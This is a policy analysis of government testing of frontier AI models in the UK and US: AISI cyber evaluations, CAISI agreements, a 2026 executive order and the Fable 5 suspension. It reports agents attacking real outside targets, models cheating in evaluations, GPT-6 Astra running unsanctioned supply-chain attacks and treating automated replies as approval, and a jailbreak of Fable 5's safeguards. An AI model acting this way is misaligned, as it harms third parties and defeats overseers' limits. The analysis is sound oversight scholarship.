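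The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of a closed system. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks, and had not told the agents to keep away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents in other runs had everything they needed and still went outside the test.

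AISI called the behaviour new and more severe than it had expected. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets, and was more surprised that the institute had run them that way. The institute partly conceded this, saying it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". A week before the alert, it had published a post on cheating by models, which it had found in all its cyber evaluations. The post showed that models were ignoring the intended rules, though it wasn't a warning of attacks on real people.

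The institute learned of the activity through general security monitoring because it had no system to monitor the evaluation as it ran. It promised to add one and to require a justification for any future internet access. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though they had not yet agreed on its scope. In October it published an update on its security changes and a separate post on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic also planned to assess the step-by-step transcripts of the Mythos 5 runs.

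The August report is the clearest sign that the institute can publish unwelcome findings. The report took seven days. It named both companies' models and gave the number of actions for each. It also embarrassed the institute, because the institute's own choices had made the incident possible.

OpenAI (2026) published an account on the same day. The institute had told OpenAI about the activity on 3 August, six days after discovering it and one day before publication. OpenAI clearly knew that the report was coming, but it may not have seen a draft or been able to ask for changes. OpenAI adds that the institute had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and which systems were off limits, but not how they could use the internet.

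The incident could also reduce the institute's access. AISI said that it could switch off a developer's filters "as a trusted testing partner". OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and of its rules on monitoring, isolation and incident reporting. The review is reasonable, given that agents using OpenAI's model acted against outsiders. But it also confirms that OpenAI decides which protections the institute may remove, and OpenAI could cite safety to refuse a test it disliked for other reasons.

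### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The institute had tested the model beforehand, but the results first appeared in OpenAI's system card. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's warning about the limits of its own alignment tests. The institute published its own report on 28 September.

The September evaluation examined whether Astra would attack software outside the limits of a security test. The institute switched off the cyber classifiers, as it had in July, but this time it simulated the internet. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on. The figures were 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

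The highest rate in OpenAI's card was 12%, less than half the institute's figure. A different set-up or definition of an attack could explain the gap, and neither percentage measures how often Astra exceeds its limits in general. Someone who read only the card would have seen only the lower figure.

The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were part of the test. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

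As with the results in OpenAI's card, the main doubt is whether Astra had noticed signs that it was in a simulation. After reading the transcripts and comparing them with earlier incidents, the institute thought it "possible" that the model would try the same thing in the real world. The institute also said that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such attacks. The result therefore applies most directly to people who run the model without those safeguards, including OpenAI's own staff and outside testers.

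The institute considered past incidents a useful source of new tests, but they reveal only failures someone has already seen. Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that finding entirely new kinds of failure remains "an urgent and open technical question".

In December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It had tested the two models on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the security design, had found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

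GPT-6.2 Astra completed the institute's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months preparing the range and had not expected any public model to complete it in 2026.

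In another set-up fault, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's admission that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The institute had also left out human defenders and turned off a Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

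The institute nevertheless described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This is fair for the task as tested, because better tools or a human helper could improve the models' results, but it would be misleading if applied to real companies, whose defenders might detect the attack. The NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British networks on their own.

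### Terms, drafts and timing

Anthropic and OpenAI presumably supplied the versions of their models that the institute tested, because no one else could have given it an unreleased model or switched off a model's filters. The reports do not include an access agreement.

| | Mythos Preview | July runs | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When tested | Before deployment | 25–28 July | Before release | 10–13 November, before release |
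| Developer's cyber filters | Not stated | Off for the two named models | Off | Off |
| Institute's report | Within two weeks of the announcement | Seven days after discovery | 25 days after release | About two weeks after release |
| Developer saw a draft | Not established | Not established, but OpenAI had a day's notice | Not established | Not established |

The institute published all its reports on unreleased models after the companies had announced or released those models. Publishing earlier would reveal an unannounced product and could help attackers prepare. The institute may also need time to check its work, since it has made errors in its set-ups. But customers who adopted GPT-6 Astra in its first three weeks had only OpenAI's summary of the institute's findings.

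The government can also see results before the public does. The institute shared its December findings with the prime minister before his speech on AI the previous day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Ministers should hear about serious risks promptly, but early access would also let them delay a report or choose its timing. Nothing suggests that this happened in December.

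Security is a reason to keep attack methods and test questions confidential, but not to withhold whether a company read a draft. The institute has released some of its testing software, so researchers can run similar evaluations. To repeat these tests, they would need the same networks and, for the model versions with filters switched off, the developer's permission.

### Models without a report

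By October 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 models. It had published the two joint reports of 2024 and results for five unnamed models, leaving more than 20 models with no published results from the institute.

The pattern continued in 2026. By 26 October, five titles on the AISI blog had named a model from a large American developer: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None had named a model from Google, Microsoft, xAI or Meta, although the institute had tested at least one Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

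The public sometimes learns about a model's test results even when the model has no report of its own. The charts in the AISI report on Mythos Preview include GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, neither of which has its own report. In November 2025 the institute also published research on the behaviour of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Readers have to know where to look for such results, and a score in a comparison chart comes with much less explanation than a full report.

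The AI Security Institute kept other work internal, at least for a time. The February 2026 estimate of how fast cyber abilities were growing became public only in May. In a July report, the institute also referred to "internal evaluations" from 2025, in which open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones.

The institute may have found nothing remarkable in the unreported models, or lacked the staff to write up every test. A company could also have supplied a model on condition that the results stayed private. That would matter most for accountability, because outsiders couldn't tell a company that insisted on secrecy from one whose model had raised no concerns. The institute plans to run "Zero Energy" on other companies' models, so it may soon have results for developers that its reports have hardly covered.

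A list of the models tested, with dates, would provide much of what the House of Commons science committee asked for in 2024 without revealing any methods. The institute's August account of the July incident doesn't give a full list even for a single evaluation, naming only two of the seven models.

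## The May 2026 US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May 2026 the US center, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Within a week the announcement disappeared from the NIST website. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had ordered its removal.

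Tom's Hardware concluded that all five major American developers were now giving the government early access to their models. That count leaves out Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments but is not mentioned in NIST's announcement. NIST did not publish the agreements, so the announcement, which is about 350 words long, is the main source for their terms.

### What the agreements provide for

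NIST wrote that the agreements "enable" the center to evaluate models before public release, assess them afterward and carry out other research. An agreement can enable testing without obliging a company to supply any particular model. Some news reports described a firmer commitment, including a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which said the companies would hand over new models before deploying them. Ministers had similarly described the Bletchley statement as a firmer commitment than it was.

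Testing before release can find weaknesses while the developer can still fix them or postpone the launch. After release, testers can examine the finished product, with the safeguards and tools that customers have, and try attacks discovered since launch. The center had done both with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. NIST does not state a minimum period of access for either.

NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this does not establish that the new agreements require them to do so.

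The agreements also support "voluntary product improvements". In practice, the center reports a weakness and the company decides what to do. This arrangement worked well with ChatGPT Agent, but repairing that weakness was quick and protected OpenAI's own customers. A company has much less reason to act on a finding that would delay a launch or remove an ability customers pay for.

According to NIST, the agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. Flexibility is useful because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But flexible terms could also let a company supply less than the center expected without breaking its agreement. Outsiders would need to read the agreements to know whether the terms allow this.

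### The TRAINS Taskforce and classified testing

NIST is a measurement agency and can't employ specialists in every kind of weapon. For this it relies on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Biden administration created on 20 November 2024. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the agency named the US center as chair and listed the first members:

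- the Department of Defense, including its chief AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA);
- ten national laboratories and their parent, the Department of Energy;
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. On 4 May 2026, the day before the center announced the new agreements, NIST updated the page to put the membership at more than 10 agencies but did not name the additional ones.

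The advantage is clear with nuclear weapons, because few people outside the Department of Energy's laboratories can judge whether a model's design for one would work. Specialists from several of the taskforce's founding agencies had also helped test o1 in late 2024.

Involving more agencies also means more people may see a company's unreleased model and its weaknesses. NIST does not say whether the companies receive the feedback evaluators give through the taskforce, or whether they may object to a particular agency. The NSA, one of the agencies involved, protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. If its staff found a flaw in a product used around the world, they might have a reason to keep it secret. No public evidence suggests this has happened, but the announcement contains no rule against it.

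Support for testing in classified environments appears to extend the center's earlier instructions. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the center to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Supporting classified testing is compatible with those instructions if another agency leads it, since Lutnick also told the center to work with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

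For classified testing, a developer may have to install a copy of its model inside a classified network, because these networks are separate from the public internet. The results may also be classified, in which case the center could not publish them, and company engineers without security clearance could not read them in full, even if their job was to fix any problems the tests found.

### What NIST did not disclose

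NIST described the three new deals only as "agreements", but it named the legal form of agreements with two other partners. Its list of news about the center, as of 4 June 2026, includes a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. These examples suggest that naming an agreement's legal form doesn't endanger security.

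NIST also did not say which models the center evaluated, who developed them or how many of the more than 40 evaluations took place before release. One model can go through several evaluations, so the number of models may be well below 40. The total may also include Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, which the center can test without an agreement. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much access American companies gave.

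Nor did NIST explain how the government protects a model while testing it. Testers can often work through a remote connection, which leaves the model on the developer's computers. If they receive a copy, they hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole the weights of a reduced-safeguard model could run it without the developer's filters or account bans. The companies presumably insisted on rules about this, but the public does not know:

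- whether the government ever holds the weights, and who may use them;
- when it must delete them, along with records of the tests;
- whether an agency may use a supplied model for anything other than evaluation and research;
- who must report a theft or leak, and to whom.

Publishing the exact security measures could help a thief. Publishing the deletion deadline or the permitted uses would carry much less risk.

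The announcement also does not cover what happens after a bad result. It includes no score at which the company must delay a release, no deadline for repairs and no provision for a second test. NIST does not say whether the center would warn the public or other agencies that already use the model. A company could therefore receive an alarming report, release the model unchanged and truthfully tell customers that the government had tested it.

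### The renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

A spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The updated agreements are therefore still memoranda of understanding, like those both companies signed in 2024.

It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their new agreements. OpenAI mentioned a "newly signed, updated agreement" in its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, about two months after Lutnick issued his instructions. This may be the renegotiated agreement that NIST announced nine months later, or the two sides may have revised the terms again. The date of Anthropic's new memorandum does not seem to be public.

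NIST attributes the changes to Lutnick's directives and to America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. Lutnick had told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to assess the state of international competition. Under the plan, the center was to work with American developers to protect businesses from AI security risks, NIST said in September 2025. It was also to help assess what foreign frontier AI projects mean for national security, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

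These documents explain the policy behind the revision but not which clauses changed. OpenAI and Anthropic may have agreed to supply more or fewer models than before, and may have gained or lost influence over publication. The new terms could also affect the UK institute, because the center's freedom to share results with it may depend on the center's contracts with developers.

### From safety to national security

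NIST's two announcements, from August 2024 and May 2026, describe similar access but give different reasons for it.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tests | Capabilities and "safety risks" | "National security-related capabilities and risks" |
| Changes to products | "Potential safety improvements" | "Voluntary product improvements" |
| Wider aim | "Safe and trustworthy AI innovation" | Government understanding of AI capabilities and international competition |
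| Foreign partner | UK institute | None mentioned |
| Policy basis | President Biden's executive order and companies' voluntary commitments | Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan |

The focus on national security changed less between the 2024 and 2026 announcements than their wording suggests. The 2024 announcement does not contain the phrase "national security", and the 2026 one does not contain the word "safety". However, the Biden administration set up the TRAINS Taskforce less than three months after the 2024 announcement, partly to maintain American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The center's published tests in 2024 also concentrated on software, cyber security and biology, and the last two are still among its priorities.

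The narrower purpose still excludes some risks. A chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user to harm himself is a safety problem, but hardly a national security one. The center could have tested for this under the 2024 wording, though its joint reports with the UK institute did not cover it. One can fairly argue that the center should leave such harms to others, since its budget is small and private researchers can study them without access to secrets.

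The emphasis on competition is a more important change, because a government that wants American companies to win has a reason not to publicize their weaknesses. Comparing American and Chinese models does help the government plan, and the center has published evaluations of DeepSeek's models. Lutnick also told the center to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The center is supposed to test American developers impartially while defending their industry abroad. DSIT faced a similar conflict while it housed the UK institute.

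### The companies' accounts

Microsoft's account of the new agreements appears to be the only detailed one from a company. Microsoft and NIST will improve methods for "adversarial assessments", in which testers look for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways a system can fail. They will develop shared data, procedures and frameworks so that others can repeat the tests. The work builds on Microsoft's research into detecting tampering with models.

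Microsoft describes a wider purpose than NIST does. The company mentions "large-scale public safety risks" alongside national security, and wants to measure safety and robustness as well as security. It also promises to apply what it learns to how it designs, tests and deploys its products, but doesn't commit to repairing any particular flaw.

A company that helps develop a test can prepare its models for it. The UK institute cites this risk to explain why it keeps its methods confidential. The center could avoid much of the risk by sharing its general methods with Microsoft but keeping the test questions private. Neither Microsoft nor NIST says whether the center will do this.

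Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have published comparable accounts. The gap is especially large for xAI, which released Grok 4 in 2025 without a safety report, so the public had little other information about its testing.

### The removal of the announcement

On 11 May, Reuters found that the link to the announcement led to an error message. The link later redirected to the center's website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Microsoft, Google and xAI made no public statement about the deletion, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

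The center's staff were told to take the page down but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. In June, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the instruction came from White House officials, who were still completing an executive order on AI testing (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the error message Reuters found.

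The announcement came during a dispute over who should test models. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the work in a civilian agency. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release, and the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large testing center under the director of national intelligence. Other officials feared that any new rules would slow American companies. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

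Commerce officials argued that if intelligence agencies took charge, companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would distrust the tests. National security officials replied that a civilian standards body was not enough for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. The agreements were already a compromise, with a civilian center in charge and security agencies taking part through the taskforce.

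The White House may have removed the announcement to avoid contradicting an unfinished order. It may also have wanted to stop the Commerce Department from establishing itself as the government's main tester. The available reports don't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

Removing the page did not necessarily end the agreements. The Journal reported in June that the center was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, but did not confirm that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had each supplied a model.

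No later report appears to describe the page as restored. On 4 June, NIST's news list did not include it but still included a September 2025 post about the center's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. A NIST email bulletin announcing the agreements was still available on 5 June. It reproduces the opening of the announcement but omits the passages on reduced safeguards, classified testing and the taskforce.

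## The June 2026 executive order and the unpublished testing framework

President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing on 2 June 2026. White House officials were still completing it when NIST's announcement disappeared. The order directs several agencies to design a voluntary system through which developers can give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides how strong those abilities must be before a model qualifies, while NIST only advises. The administration finished the framework for carrying out the order by early August. The order is public, but the administration showed the framework only to selected companies.

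### How the order came about

Trump had revoked President Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office, and his administration had resisted most proposals that might slow the industry. According to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, the administration's position changed after the arrival of models such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

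The White House had invited leading AI executives to a late-May signing of an almost identical draft of the order, but abruptly postponed the event, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump said he did not want the federal government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Law firms advising AI companies saw the order as a shift towards closer federal oversight. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, described a notable shift from a "nearly hands-off approach".

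### What the order provides for

The third section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers testing and gives three officials the lead: the treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the NSA's director; and the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the system. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

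Under the order, the Treasury, CISA and the NSA share the work on both the cyber benchmark and the access framework, but the NSA's director decides the threshold. Some accounts, such as Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, instead assign the benchmark to the NSA and the framework to all three agencies. The order gives no reason for the Treasury's leading role in testing. Under another section, the Treasury also leads a clearinghouse that works with companies to find software flaws and distribute patches.

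The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for advanced cyber abilities. They use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War. NIST is not on this shorter list. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could share very little.

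Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing is covered, but the executive order does not specify who answers. Its sentence about the NSA's director refers to the threshold, and its clause about individual models mentions only "the Federal Government". In practice, the agency that sets a secret threshold is probably best placed to apply it.

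Under the order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". CBS News and others describe this as up to 30 days before public release, but public release can come weeks after the release to partners if the developer starts with a small group of customers. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government three days of access and still be taking part.

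The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves the details to the framework. These requirements can protect a developer from leaks and misuse of its model, but the order contains no requirement to publish the findings, even in summary.

**Trusted partners.** The government and the developer also work together to choose which partners receive a covered model early. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might benefit from access to such models. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners, although early access to a leading model could be very valuable to a company.

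The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits what agencies can do under that section, but the order preserves their existing powers under other laws. It also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

### How the order differs from the center's agreements

| | The US center's agreements | The June order |
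|---|---|---|
| Lead | The center, within NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with NIST consulted |
| Models | "Major new models" in 2024, later terms unpublished | Models above the NSA's cyber threshold |
| Risks | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber abilities |
| Time before release | Not stated | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Choice of early customers | Not mentioned | Made jointly by government and developer |
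| Public text | Announcements only | The order, but not the framework |

The order does not mention the center or end its agreements, so a developer may have to deal with both systems. Outsiders can read the order's basic terms, which is an advantage over the agreements. But the order also involves the government in deciding who may use a model first, while the center's agreements concern testing and research.

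The order largely resolved the dispute between the Commerce Department and national security officials in the officials' favour. The NSA knows a great deal about how attackers exploit software, and its staff can use classified knowledge to judge whether a model's abilities are new. However, an intelligence agency's findings are less likely to become public than a standards body's.

The agency's interest extends beyond covered models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part. A practical reason for wide access is that the government cannot know whether a model passes the threshold until someone tests it. The public can't tell how far this access goes in practice, or whether the NSA may use the models for other purposes.

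The Atlantic Council proposes making the center the lead evaluator, arguing that a standards body working under "public agreements" is more transparent than classified benchmarking. This overstates the contrast, because NIST has not published its agreements with developers and the center stopped publishing its assessments in June. Still, the center published detailed reports in 2024 and could do so again, whereas the order makes the benchmarking process classified from the start. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that the center would need more money and a confirmed director for this role.

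The Atlantic Council also notes that companies may stop sharing information with any agency that could use it to restrict their models. It therefore argues that the threshold for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls rather than the order to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

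Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the directive, so Anthropic is not the only source for the government's role.

The suspension followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws the model found were minor, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 100 cyber security leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

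Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide who was right. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by the Atlantic Council, that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

Testing before release had not protected the company. Anthropic said its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, though it had warned that narrower ones were likely to exist.

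Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council's summary of the letter lifting the controls, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and "coordinate on future models". Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic and the government had reached these terms in private.

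Anthropic's work with the government on its next models thus became part of a settlement that ended a legal restriction. The order did not require this, but the settlement makes it harder to call the company's later cooperation voluntary.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government delayed OpenAI's next model by asking the company to limit its release, without using export controls. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 while officials built their testing framework. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

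OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). About 20 partners received the model at launch.

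The government had early access to GPT-5.6 and then helped decide who else would get it. This closely resembled the process in the June 2026 executive order, although the agencies had not yet finished the testing framework. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

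On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restricted launch therefore lasted about two weeks. OpenAI could presumably have refused the request, but Anthropic's models were still offline when the request came, and OpenAI knew what the Commerce Department could do.

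### The framework of August 2026

Shortly before the deadline, companies still did not know how the reviews would work, which models they would cover or whether taking part would really be optional, according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration also did not disclose who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*) or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

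The press learned more about who was involved than about what the document contained. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios' coverage. The official said the administration was working with many more companies.

The next day officials briefed a handful of technology companies and told them the framework would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it. People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for reviews they knew little about.

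According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had generally excluded smaller developers and those that release open models. So the companies best able to hire lawyers and lobbyists also knew the most about the rules.

CBS News reported that by 10 September the White House had not published the framework or said when it might. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because Altman told Axios. He called the process "productive", which does not show what the reviewers tested, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

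The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become pressing in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute. The executive order does not ban such sharing. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials based this request on a written rule or decided it separately.

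No later report appears to describe a release of the framework. In mid-November, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an article about a bill to make NSA reviews compulsory, still described the government's approach as voluntary.

### Whether taking part is voluntary

On paper, a developer can ignore the whole process. The dispute is about what would happen to a company that did.

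Law firms raised the issue before either company had faced restrictions. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but backed by considerable institutional structure, including classified benchmarks and a review period before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules, and said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Skadden was giving clients practical advice and did not claim that the order already compels anyone.

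Others did make that claim. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the system a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, reached the same conclusion.

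The June cases support part of this argument. A request carries more weight when the government has just shut down a competitor's product, and OpenAI restricted its launch despite disliking the arrangement. But the Commerce Department could have used its existing powers without the order, and both cases came before the framework was finished. They show that the government can restrict a release, but they don't show that it punishes companies for declining a review.

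A clear test of whether the system is voluntary would be whether a company suffered for refusing a review and releasing its model anyway. Outsiders have no list of participants to help them find such a company. The secrecy therefore makes it equally hard for the administration to show that the system is voluntary and for its critics to prove that it is compulsory.

OpenAI wrote in June that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. But OpenAI was also helping to develop the framework and wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases. A known national procedure would suit a large developer better than negotiating each launch with the White House. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the existing approach as a series of interventions in particular companies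 without clear rules.

A standard can only provide that predictability to companies that know what it requires. The framework may provide it to OpenAI, which commented on the draft, but cannot provide it to a developer that has not seen the framework.

In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the order against Fable 5 did not meet that standard.

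### The risk of favouritism

Discretion also worries people who would accept some form of review. Before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, argued that a government that controls a company's access to revenue could extract concessions from it. The institute warned that these concessions might serve the public at first but later become a way to control what models may output.

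The Center for American Progress applies this concern to Trump's record. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute still before the courts. The group fears that an administration could secretly demand political changes to a model, or delay one company while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested. It also raises the possibility that the White House could accept one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other.

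These cases are hypothetical, and the group acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government also restricted OpenAI, although it sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic a legal order. But it is unclear what would prevent favouritism, because the executive order has no published criteria for choosing partners and no way for a rejected one to appeal.

Even an impartial review can favour large companies, because they can more easily absorb a delay and the cost of dealing with several agencies. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warned that government vetting could protect established companies from new competitors. The NSA's threshold may spare most small developers, since few of them build models with the strongest cyber abilities. But the best open models are only months behind closed ones in the UK institute's cyber tests, so the developers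 of those open models may reach the threshold without knowing where it is.

### What needs to stay secret

The administration has given little public explanation for keeping the framework secret. According to tportal, officials would share the testing methods and the criteria for covered models only with developers and researchers who needed them. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about why it was withholding the framework or respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News.

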